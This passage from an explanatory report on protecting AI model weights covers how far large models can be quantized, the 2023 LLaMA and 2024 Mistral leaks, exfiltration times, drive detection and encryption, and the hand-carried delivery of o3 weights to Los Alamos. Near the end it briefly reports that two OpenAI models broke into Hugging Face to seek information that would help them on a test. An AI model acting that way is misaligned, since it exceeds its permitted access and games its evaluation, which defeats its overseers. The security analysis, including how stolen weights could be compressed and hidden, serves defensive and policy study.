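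At 16 bits per parameter, V4 Pro would take up 3.2 TB, and lossless compression could reduce that to about 2.2 TB. Plain rounding to 8 bits shrinks the model to 1.6 TB with very little error.

Lossless compression can be applied after rounding, but rounding leaves less repetition to remove. The weights in each table roughly follow a bell curve, so the 16 codes of the 4-bit format are used fairly evenly, and each code carries between 3.7 and 3.9 bits of information. The shared multipliers compress better because they are similar to one another. Lossless compression might save about a tenth of the 865 GB. Someone short of space would save more by removing another bit per parameter, if the model still performs well enough.

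### What each step costs in capability

No published test of V4 Pro directly compares 8 bits with 4. The 8-bit base model and the 4-bit released model were trained differently, so any difference in their scores would mostly reflect the training.

NVIDIA's results look like such a comparison at first sight. The company converted the August model to NVFP4 and compared the two versions on six tests:

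| Test | "FP8" | NVFP4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate-level science questions | 88.51 | 88.42 |
| Recall from long documents | 68.67 | 69.33 |
| Customer-service tasks | 96.49 | 98.25 |
| Scientific programming | 53.45 | 53.75 |
| Following precise instructions | 76.53 | 75.68 |
| Hard tasks on a command line | 51.39 | 50.69 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. The largest, on customer service, is two more successes in 114 tasks. NVIDIA (2026) reports similar results for the April model on five tests.

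The column headed "FP8" shows results for DeepSeek's released model, whose experts are already in 4 bits. NVFP4 uses the same 16 codes as DeepSeek's 4-bit format, with a finer multiplier, so most of the weights could be converted without changing their values. NVIDIA's version also rounds the intermediate numbers that pass through the experts, and the tests mainly show that this rounding does no harm. They provide almost no evidence about the effect of reducing weights from 8 bits to 4.

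The same reservation applies to AMD's *DeepSeek V4 Pro MXFP4*, another 4-bit version. It solved 93.6% of a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 94.9% for the released model. The gap is about 17 problems, and some of it could be chance.

Older models that DeepSeek trained in 8 bits throughout provide better evidence. Zhao, Shen and colleagues rounded the weights of two of them, V3 and R1, which have 671 billion parameters each (*Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, 2025). They found little loss at 4 bits, even though they rounded after training. A standard 3-bit method did worse, but a variant that gave more bits to the sensitive parts came close to the 4-bit version on most tests.

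The best evidence on V4 Pro itself below 4 bits comes from 6block, which measured perplexity, an indicator of how well a model predicts real text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean (an average that multiplies values instead of adding them) of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 1, and higher scores are worse.

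| Bits per parameter | Size | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.88 | 764 GB | 1.62 | 62% |
| 3.15 | 620 GB | 1.67 | 60% |
| 2.99 | 587 GB | 1.76 | 57% |
| 2.4 | 478 GB | 4.47 | 22% |
| 2.2 | 431 GB | 21.68 | 5% |
| 1.89 | 372 GB | 3.70 | 27% |
| 1.72 | 337 GB | 4.11 | 24% |

Compressing the model to as few as 3 bits per parameter does little damage, but the versions at 2.4 and 2.2 bits are much worse. 6block withheld those two because smaller files did better, and it suspects that the 2-bit formats in its software fail on models of this kind. That seems right, because the version at 1.72 bits did much better, which would not happen if 2.2 bits were too few.

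This leaves some doubt about the quality, though not the size, of antirez's 465 GB file, which uses one of those 2-bit formats for two thirds of the expert parameters. But the file was made from the April model, and antirez used a different format for the remaining third and may have chosen the roundings differently.

6block's numbers also have limits. The test text is about 6,000 tokens from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 1.6 is remarkably low for ordinary prose, which suggests that the model was trained on many of the articles and partly memorized them. Rounding may well harm exact recall sooner than it harms reasoning. 6block warns that it did not test mathematics, programming or general knowledge, and that every version was rounded twice, first by DeepSeek and then by 6block.

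Even less is known about the quality of the 2.5-bit version of Kimi K3. Its developer confirmed that it loads and generates text at about 57 tokens per second for a single user, but reports no formal test results, so it could be nearly as good as the original or much worse. The file is 965 GB, close to the size rule's estimate. It uses 3 bits for the experts in layers 1 to 32, 2 bits for those in the next 59 layers and 4 bits for those in the last layer.

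On this evidence, a large model loses very little performance at 4 bits per parameter and a modest amount at about 3 bits. At 2 bits it still produces text, but it may lose the abilities that made it worth taking.

### How much information a parameter holds

Rounding to 2 bits may do so much damage because the parameters hold more than 2 bits of information each. Two groups of researchers have used different methods to try to measure how much they hold.

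Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a series called *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. They chose every birthday and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained and could count how much the models reproduced. After enough repetitions of the text, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce this, but rounding to 4 bits after training cut it to about 0.7.

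In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit parameters doubled the models' size but raised their capacity by less than a tenth.

V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 400 GB at 2 bits each and 720 GB at 3.6 bits. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 130 TB of text, which is plenty to fill that space. The steep loss between 3 and 2.4 bits falls between the 2-bit and 3.6-bit estimates.

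The agreement could be a coincidence. Both experiments used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than V4 Pro. They also measured how much a network can memorize, and a network can lose many memorized facts before it loses the ability to write a program.

V4 Flash, a model from the same family, has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as V4 Pro, and took up 160 GB in April. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists scores for both at their highest reasoning setting. Flash scored 34.1 and Pro 57.9 on short factual questions, but they were much closer on graduate-level science questions (88.1 and 90.1) and competitive programming (91.6 and 93.5). So most of the extra parameters seem to hold facts, while much of the ability to reason fits in a far smaller file.

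Someone compressing a finished model cannot easily separate the two, because rounding damages every part of the network and the experts do not divide neatly by subject. A developer can instead start again with a smaller network and train it well, as DeepSeek did with Flash. By the end of July, an updated Flash beat the April version of Pro on all ten tests that DeepSeek lists. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, Flash scored 54.4 and Pro scored 12.8. Better training has therefore reduced the size of the smallest file with a given level of ability at least as much as compression has.

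### Do longer-trained models tolerate rounding less well?

A network trained on little text for its size probably has spare capacity, so rounding its parameters discards detail it hardly uses. With more training, the same parameters have to store more, so rounding should do more damage.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), using hundreds of training runs with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For rounding after training, the added error roughly followed this formula:

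added error = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P ÷ c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits each parameter keeps. C, a, b and c are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The added error rises with more training data and falls with more parameters, and each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor. In extreme cases, a model trained for longer was worse after rounding than one that stopped earlier. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), after rounding more than 1,500 snapshots of models at different stages of training.

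The experiments used dense models, so their implications for V4 Pro are unclear. V4 Pro was trained on about 21 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, which is few by current standards and suggests that it should tolerate rounding well. The ratio rises to about 670 if we count only the 49 billion parameters that each token uses, which suggests the opposite. Each expert processes only a small share of the training text, so the lower ratio is probably the better guide for the experts, which determine the size of the file. That would fit 6block's finding of little damage down to 3 bits, but nobody appears to have tested the formula on a mixture-of-experts model of this size.

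If developers keep training on more text without adding parameters, their models should become harder to compress afterwards. Developers can avoid this by training with the rounding in place from the start. In 2025 Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a model with 2 billion parameters that can each take only three values (−1, 0 or 1), which requires 1.58 bits per parameter. Microsoft reported results close to those of ordinary models of similar size. So a useful network doesn't always need 3 bits per parameter, although a model with 2 billion parameters is weak evidence about one with 2 trillion.

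Research published in January 2026 found that weights can also shrink much further if the recipient can retrain them afterwards, but it tested the capability of the restored models only at small sizes.

At 3 bits per parameter, a closed frontier model with 1 to 6 trillion parameters would take up about 0.4 to 2.3 TB. That is a reasonable estimate of how small someone could make a stolen model today by ordinary rounding and still expect it to work nearly as well as before. Going lower would be risky for anyone who couldn't test and repair the result.

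### What a smaller file changes for someone who hides it

Compression makes little difference to how easily a person can carry the weights. Even the 1.6 TB base model fits on a 2 TB memory card the size of a fingernail, and such cards are already on sale. Shrinking the model to 465 GB lets it fit on a cheaper card. It also makes the file faster to copy, which matters if someone has only a few minutes with the computer that holds it.

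Compression has a larger effect on the equipment needed to run the model. A server with eight H200 chips has 1.13 TB of memory, which is too little for Kimi K3 at its full size of 1.56 TB but enough for the 2.5-bit version. The 465 GB version of V4 Pro could just fit into the memory of a desktop computer, the 512 GB Mac Studio that Apple sold in 2025, and antirez labels the collection as suitable for Apple's chips.

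The Mac Studio could produce at most about 25 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. For each token it has to read 24 billion expert parameters at 2.25 bits, which is about 7 GB, and about 25 billion others at a little over 8 bits, which is about 26 GB. That is about 33 GB per token, and the machine can read 819 GB per second. In practice the rate would be lower, and the machine could serve only one or a few users.

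Inspectors who look for the hardware instead of the file can still find a service with thousands of users, or a project that runs many copies of a model at once. A single copy of V4 Pro at 2 bits would be harder to find, because it could run on a desktop machine that draws less power than a kettle. It is uncertain how much of the original model's ability that copy would keep, but a thief may accept lower quality. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was also a quantized copy.

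## The leaks of LLaMA in 2023 and of a Mistral model in 2024

The weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked in March 2023, and a quantized Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Each company had given the files to outsiders it had chosen, and one of them passed the files on, certainly in Mistral's case and very probably in Meta's. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in.

### How LLaMA spread

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and invited researchers to apply for the weights. Meta sent approved applicants a download link. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the whole family on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets people fetch a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to switch off. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine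 learning engineer, found that the leaked files matched the ones Meta had distributed.

The files total 235,164,838,073 bytes, or 235 GB, according to a download page by shawwn. Figures of 219 or 220 GB are in gibibytes. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Together they have 118 billion parameters, which would take up 236 GB at 16 bits each, so the total agrees with the size rule. The Verge gives the third model 30 billion parameters, which would make the total 230 GB, so 33 billion fits better. The largest model alone takes up about 130 GB.

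Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who uses the name shawwn, helped distribute the leaked files. He told The Verge, in an interview he later posted in full (shawwn, 2023), that when he started the torrent, it was going to take more than 16 hours. The pieces that had already arrived included a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser used it to download the files directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes (MB) per second, a rate at which the whole set takes 18 minutes.

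He then told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It was about two in the morning. Ninety minutes later, Presser had a full copy on a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare and had pointed his download program to it.

Large files had been hard to distribute this way mainly because of cost. Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers. At an illustrative rate of ten cents per gigabyte, Presser would have paid $23.50 for each download of the full set, or $23,500 for a thousand. Cloudflare's service charged nothing for outgoing data. Presser assumed that thousands of people used his copy.

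Running the model took more skill than downloading it. For the first few days, most people who tried LLaMA thought it was poor. Presser found that the problem was the settings in Meta's sample program. For instance, they included no penalty for repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. He changed the settings, published his version, and judged the results close to GPT-3.

Hardware was the other obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own machines that could run the largest LLaMA model. Quantization was already reducing the hardware needed. By 5 March, two days after the leak, one user reported running the 65-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on a single rented chip with 80 GB of memory, for $1.50 an hour. The model would not have fitted at 16 bits. Eight days after the leak, the software developer Willison reported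 in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that the smallest model ran on his laptop as a 4 GB file.

### What Meta could do afterwards

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023), a spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. According to Vice, no major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before.

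Meta asked websites to remove copies. On Hugging Face, a staff member, osanseviero, posted in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested the removal of one copy, and invited both sides to discuss it in public. On 20 March a contractor for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing programs. The contractor named only Presser's page, but added that most of the copies other users had made of it infringed copyright to the same extent. When such a claim involves more than a hundred copies, GitHub treats them all alike, so it applied the notice to 403 pages at once.

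Presser's page offered a short program for downloading LLaMA. The weights were on Cloudflare's servers and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them, and GitHub had no control over either. Meta's notice came 17 days after the torrent appeared, and by then anyone with an ordinary connection could have fetched the files many times over.

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world, without monitoring or oversight. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used against further copying, and whether it had tried to track where the model went. They also asked whether Meta had considered alternatives, such as access through an online service or in a restricted environment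 that Meta ran. The weakness of the release was that every approved researcher held a complete copy that Meta could not supervise.

Tracing the leaker was probably easier than containing the leak. Presser thought that Meta generated a separate link for each person. If so, Meta could identify the leaker by looking up whose link was in the torrent. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the origin of the files. Identifying the leaker could have helped to punish that person or deter others, but it would not have contained the leak, because thousands of strangers already had the weights.

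Biderman expected the leak to damage trust and make people more reluctant to release their models. But in July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Mistral used Llama 2 as the base for the model that leaked in 2024.

### The Mistral copy

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* (2024). The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan. Users there noticed the model first, and people on X and LinkedIn were soon discussing it.

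The page did not name the model's maker, but it included instructions to format questions as for a Mistral model, and some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The model's quality also attracted attention. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in early tests by users, the model matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's best open model, and that on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4.

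Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the model was his company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He wrote that the file was a quantized and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. A watermark here is a hidden mark that helps an owner recognize its file and sometimes identify which customer received it. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the employee.

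Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face take the files down. Instead, Mensch edited the description on the leaker's page, with the note "Might consider attribution". About a year later, miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, still listed all the files and included Mensch's edit.

The model's age helps explain his relaxed response. Mistral had finished the leaked model's main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and had made progress since. The leak may also have been good advertising. A company whose newest model had leaked would have had more reason to take legal action, though Meta's experience suggests that this would not have got the file back.

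### What the smaller size changed

The leaker posted the model in three sizes. Each file is a complete version, so a user needs only one of them. The company Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) gives the model's size as 69 billion parameters, which makes it possible to work out the bits per parameter:

| File | Size | Bits per parameter | Download at 100 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
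| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 3.0 | 34 minutes |
| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 4.8 | 55 minutes |
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 5.7 | 65 minutes |
| At 16 bits (calculated) | 138 GB | 16 | 3.1 hours |

Even the largest file would fit on one dual-layer Blu-ray disc. Compression cut the download by about two hours, but it mattered more that it reduced the hardware needed to run the model. Di Ferrante's workstation, which The Verge described as more than most people have, held four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. The 16-bit model would not have fitted in the combined memory of all four, but the 4-bit file fits on two. LLaMA's first users had to wait for volunteers to compress it, whereas the Mistral copy could run on small machines the day it appeared.

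The leaked copy also had a drawback, because the detail lost in rounding cannot be recovered. By 30 January a user called 152334H had converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits, which was convenient because most software for modifying models is designed for 16-bit files. An engineer quoted by VentureBeat called the result "a good unquantized version", which is misleading because the conversion did not restore the lost detail.

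People soon built new models from it. The one on Hugging Face's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* page consists of three overlapping 40-layer stretches of the converted model, stacked to make a model with 120 layers and 103 billion parameters. The page lists the "leaked model" among its credits and recommends Mistral's newer official models. An owner who wanted to remove every copy would therefore have had to look for files with different sizes, formats and names.

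Mistral had already sent the file to the customer, and the employee could have posted a 138 GB file almost as easily, so the leaked file's small size does not explain how it leaked.

### How long a weight file takes to copy

Network speeds are given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the calculation needs a factor of eight:

seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

Transferring Kimi K3's 1.56 TB over a connection of 1 gigabit (10^9 bits) per second takes 12,480 seconds, or about three and a half hours. The table gives the transfer times for the other cases, including a closed model at the top of the range estimated earlier.

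| File | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, all four models (235 GB) | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 2 bits (465 GB) | 10.3 hours | 62 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Large closed model (6 TB) | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes |

The lowest speed in the table is typical of a decent home connection, and the highest is ordinary inside a data centre. Real transfers are somewhat slower than the table shows, because other traffic shares the line and the computers at both ends also limit the speed.

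The LLaMA torrent ran at about 11 MB per second on 4 March, so downloading the full set of weights took six hours. A server in Chicago downloaded them in 98 minutes at 40 MB per second, and Presser reached 220 MB per second. At those three speeds, Kimi K3 would take 39 hours, 11 hours and 2 hours respectively.

A thief may be able to copy a weight file faster than an organization can react. Meta closed the leaked link within two hours of Presser's announcement, which is quick for a large company in the middle of the night. In that time, someone with Presser's connection could have downloaded the LLaMA set six times, or Kimi K3 about once. On a fast connection, a theft of several terabytes that starts on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning.

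### Why the size may help the defender

The same numbers also give some reason for hope, because model weights are far larger than most secrets. A long document might take up 5 MB, which crosses a 1-gigabit connection in 0.04 seconds. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, is more than 300,000 times as large, equivalent to about 500 million pages of plain text. A site that knows how much data it normally sends out may notice a transfer of that size, possibly before it finishes.

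The research organization RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, says that the size of frontier models makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". It contrasts the weights with a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and which many more employees need to know. Although the company uses the weights all day, few people need to read the whole file freely, so there is seldom a good reason to transfer all of it.

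RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, but it lists the point about size among its technical assumptions, so it did not set out to test it. How far the point holds depends on the site. A terabyte leaving a small research office would be unusual, while a company that distributes films or software may send out many terabytes every day. RAND also assumes that frontier models will grow substantially, but weight files have grown much more slowly than parameter counts.

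The two leaks do not settle the matter either. Mistral had given the file to its customer, and Meta's servers were sending LLaMA to approved applicants every day, so another download from those servers looked normal. Meta shut off the link soon after Presser publicized it, but someone at Meta may have read his post.

Most importantly, the argument assumes that whoever runs the network wants to keep the weights from leaving it. A company guarding against thieves does, but a company or government secretly keeping a copy of a model it promised to delete does not, because the people who could notice the transfer are the ones making it. An inspector would need independent access to the site's records, and even those would not reveal a copy that someone had carried out on a drive.

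### The record of thefts

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited LLaMA and the Mistral model. Its count included no theft of weights that a company had kept entirely on its own servers. A brief web search in October 2026 found no confirmed theft of that kind since then, though a closer search of news reports might. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, but according to TechCentral.ie (2026) they were looking for information that would help them on a test.

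The small number of known leaks is weak evidence that theft is rare, because both came to light when someone posted the files publicly. A government or rival company that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret and run the model in private. The victim would still have its own copy, so it might never notice the theft, and if it did, it might prefer not to tell its customers.

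## OpenAI's o3 carried into Los Alamos in briefcases, 2025

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, carried the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases into Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The weights were for Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers. o3 reasons step by step before it answers, and it was much more capable than LLaMA and the Mistral model, which had spread over networks. OpenAI had released o3 a month earlier, but only as a service running on computers it controlled.

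The journalist Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had already announced that o3 was running on Venado. The NNSA (2025), the government agency responsible for nuclear weapons, published nearly the same announcement but referred only to "o-series" models, OpenAI's name for the family. Neither announcement mentions briefcases, so the account of how the model was delivered rests on Keating's report, and he was not there at the time.

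The delivery followed an agreement made in January 2025. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The laboratory needed its own copy of the weights because its computers are not connected to the internet.

The weights seem to have arrived before Venado joined a classified network. The laboratory said on 1 May, in *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), that the machine was moving to one. Six weeks later, *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025) still described the move as upcoming. Vox dates the move to August. Until then, scientists used the system for a wide range of research, and some projects lost access when it moved.

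The published accounts do not mention the file's size or number format, the number of drives, or encryption. Venado's hardware does little to narrow down the size or format. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, and if each has the standard version's 96 GB of fast memory, the machine can hold about 246 TB of weights, far more than any plausible model needs. The chips can calculate directly with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers but not 4-bit ones, so 8 or 16 bits is a reasonable guess for the format, although software can unpack 4-bit weights as it runs. The earlier estimate of 0.6 to 6 TB for closed models is probably the best available for o3 too, although it was meant for the models of 2026.

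### How much fits in a briefcase

Storage is now so compact that one briefcase would have been plenty. The table shows how many copies of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (893 GB) fit on one item of each storage type. A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data on memory chips and has no moving parts. LTO is the most common format for computer tape.

| Item | Capacity | Dimensions | Weight | Copies of K3 | Copies of V4 Pro |
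| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| microSD card | 2 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | about 0.3 g | 1 | 2 |
| microSD card (announced) | 4 TB | 15 × 11 × 1 mm | about 0.3 g | 2 | 4 |
| SD card (announced) | 8 TB | 32 × 24 × 2 mm | about 2 g | 5 | 8 |
| Portable SSD (Samsung T5 EVO) | 8 TB | 95 × 40 × 17 mm | 102 g | 5 | 8 |
| Tape cartridge (LTO-10) | 30 TB | 105 × 102 × 22 mm | about 200 g | 19 | 33 |
| Data-centre SSD (U.2 format) | 245.76 TB | 100 × 70 × 15 mm | about 200 g | 157 | 275 |

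The weights marked "about" are typical figures that vary between makers, and the data-centre drive's figure is the roughest. They don't need to be very accurate to show that a person could carry any item in the table in a coat pocket.

SanDisk presented the two cards in August 2024 and planned to sell them in 2025, but in mid-2026 samples were still only "almost ready to ship", according to Digital Camera World's *World's first 8TB SD and 4TB microSD cards are coming soon!* (2026). Both belong to a new class of card for capacities above 2 TB, and Notebookcheck's *SanDisk's first SD cards up to 8 TB (SDUC)* warns that existing card readers cannot handle them. The SD Association, which sets the standard, says that some industries already receive cards of this class, and the standard allows up to 128 TB, according to TechRadar's *SDUC cards in multi-terabyte capacities are already shipping*.

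Carrying a larger model doesn't require waiting for these cards, because weight files usually come in pieces that can be spread across several cards. Four ordinary 2 TB cards can hold a 6 TB model, and together they weigh about as much as a paper clip.

Small cards are slow to fill, though. Tom's Hardware's *8TB SD cards are set to ship shortly after a two-year delay* (2026) lists SanDisk's new Ultra cards with a theoretical maximum speed of 104 MB per second and a guaranteed minimum of 10 MB per second for sustained writing. Copying K3 onto one would take 4.2 hours at the maximum and 43 hours at the minimum. Samsung rates its portable drive at up to 460 MB per second, and at that speed the copy would take just under an hour. A thief has to choose between a card that is easier to hide and a drive that spends less time connected to the computer.

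The drive at the other end of the table is Micron's, which HotHardware's *Micron Ships 245TB SSD* describes as the largest SSD on the market. Micron began shipping it in May 2026, according to The Component Club's *Micron Starts Shipping 245TB 6600 ION Data Center SSD* (2026), and KIOXIA has a series that reaches the same capacity. Fifty of these drives would fit in a large briefcase, weigh about 10 kg and store nearly 8,000 copies of K3. In May 2025 the largest drives held about half as much, which would still have been far more than OpenAI needed. The extra briefcases may have contained spare copies or installation equipment.

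Tape is less convenient for a thief because reading it takes a special drive that costs thousands of dollars. But it is cheap for institutions that store a lot of data, and it lasts for decades. Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on shelves of tape cartridges, which a robot fetches. "The world's nuclear information is right in there," Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox.

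Carrying data can also be faster than sending it. If the journey from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to Los Alamos takes eight hours, a traveller with a 6 TB file moves data at an average of 1.7 gigabits per second, faster than a good office connection. A traveller with one full 245.76 TB drive averages 68 gigabits per second. These rates don't include the time it takes to copy the data on and off the drive.

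### What a search can detect

An unplugged drive gives off no heat, radio signal or radiation. Instruments can detect plutonium in a closed case by its radiation, but a searcher has to probe for a drive to find it.

X-ray scanners are good at finding a drive in a bag, because metal and circuit boards absorb more of the rays than cloth or paper and show up as dark shapes. A portable SSD is easy to recognize by its outline, but a microSD card is harder to spot, especially inside a camera or another device that normally holds one. Walk-through metal detectors are less useful, because operators set them to detect weapons and a card contains very little metal.

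Security teams who search rooms for hidden microphones use another instrument, the non-linear junction detector. It sends a radio wave at one frequency and detects echoes at two and three times that frequency. Ordinary metal reflects the wave unchanged. The junctions inside a chip conduct better in one direction than the other, which distorts the wave and produces the higher frequencies, even when the chip has no power. Rusty metal can do the same, but its echo is usually stronger at three times the original frequency, while a chip's is usually stronger at twice it. The method works only at short range, so an operator has to sweep a room or a person slowly.

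Police forces also use dogs to find storage devices. Jack Hubball, a chemist at Connecticut's state forensic laboratory, looked for a smell that the devices have in common and settled on the compound triphenylphosphine oxide. The state police trained their first dogs to find it in the early 2010s. During a 2015 search of a suspect's house in Indiana, a Labrador called Bear found a flash drive that human searchers had missed.

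The compound probably comes from the resin that encases the chips, since makers often use a closely related chemical to harden it. If so, the dogs are responding to packaged electronics in general. They can still help find a memory card taped behind a drawer in a bedroom, but not in a data centre, where they would react to thousands of drives.

All these methods find devices, but devices are common. Apple has sold a phone with 2 TB of storage since 2025, so an employee's own phone may have room for K3. Searches are much more useful where electronics are banned, as in the secure areas of a weapons laboratory, because a guard who finds a memory card there does not need to know what is on it or distinguish it from permitted devices.

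Even then, small cards get through. Edward Snowden, who took classified files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, wrote in his memoir *Permanent Record* (2019) that he carried memory cards past the guards in a Rubik's Cube, in his sock and in his cheek. In 2006 a Los Alamos contractor took classified documents home on a flash drive, and the laboratory found out because police found them there during a drug investigation.

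Each of these failures happened at a single building with guards at the door and a strict list of what people could bring in. An inspector checking whether a country has kept a forbidden model would have to search every office, home and bank vault in the country, most of them full of permitted electronics.

The supercomputer is far easier to find than the briefcases. Venado fills dozens of cabinets about eight feet tall, in a refrigerated hall where Keating noticed the roar of the fans. But the weights of a model the size of K3 would fit on about 17 of Venado's 2,560 chips, or less than 1%. Finding a large computer shows that someone could run a forbidden model on it, but not whether anyone is doing so.

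### What an encrypted drive reveals

An inspector who finds a drive can plug it in and look for weight files, unless the drive is encrypted. Encryption scrambles the data with a key, a long secret number, so anyone without the key sees what looks like random bits.

AES, the usual method for encrypting drives, can use 256-bit keys, of which there are 2^256, or about 10^77. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Attackers instead look for a weak password, a flaw in the software or a person who will tell them the key.

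An inspector cannot tell whether a properly encrypted drive contains a model. Encrypted weights, films and accounts all look like random bits, as does an empty drive that has been wiped with random data. The inspector can still measure the drive's capacity, which limits how much it could hold. A 256 GB drive is too small for the whole of K3, but a 2 TB drive could contain K3, a laptop backup or no data at all.

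The inspector can ask for the key. Refusing would look suspicious in some settings, but companies and governments routinely encrypt drives and have good reasons to keep most of them private. The owner can also say, sometimes truthfully, that nobody remembers the key.

Encryption would have been just as useful to OpenAI. A robber who took the briefcases could not have read the drives without the key, which could have travelled separately. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and one common system converts it into 24 ordinary words that a person can memorize. We can't tell from the armed escort whether OpenAI encrypted the drives. A careful company might guard even an encrypted drive, because someone might steal the key later and because losing the briefcases would be embarrassing whatever was on them.

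Once the weights reached Venado, someone had to decrypt them before the chips could use them. At that point, their protection depended on the laboratory's network, staff and physical security.

### What guards and locks can prove

Before departure, OpenAI could have calculated the hash of each file and put a numbered seal on each case. If the seals were intact and the hashes matched on arrival, the laboratory would know it had received the complete files, unaltered. If the guards had also kept the cases in sight for the whole trip, both sides would have good reason to believe that nobody had copied the weights. Whether OpenAI and the guards took these steps is not public.

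The drive can provide some evidence of whether anyone has copied its contents. Fast modern drives follow a standard called NVMe, which requires them to keep a running total of the data read from them. The total goes up by one for every 512,000 bytes, so copying K3 would raise it by about 3 million. An unchanged total suggests that nobody has read the drive in the ordinary way. It is weaker evidence if an expert could have altered the drive's internal software or read the memory chips directly.

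Without an unbroken record of who held the original, recovering it does little to show that nobody copied it. In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives with classified information about disarming nuclear weapons had disappeared from a vault. The drives turned up the following month behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched. The investigators found no evidence of espionage but could not rule out that someone had copied the drives while they were missing.

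Four years later the laboratory stopped most of its work because two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Someone had recorded their labels in the inventory without making them. Storage devices are hard to track even for an organization that wants an accurate count.

The delivery to Los Alamos also created new copies of the weights. OpenAI kept its own copy, and the laboratory's had to go from the drives onto Venado's storage system, then into the memory of the chips that ran it. If all of Venado's chips ran K3, their memory could hold about 150 copies of the weights at once. The copies in memory disappear when the power goes off, but those on the storage system and the original drives remain. The laboratory may also make backups, as computing centres do.

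Guarding the briefcases could not protect the copies of the weights in OpenAI's data centres, which depend on the company's own security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some staff considered the company's controls so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily. The complaints it describes concern code and research, so they are indirect evidence about the security of the weights. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security.

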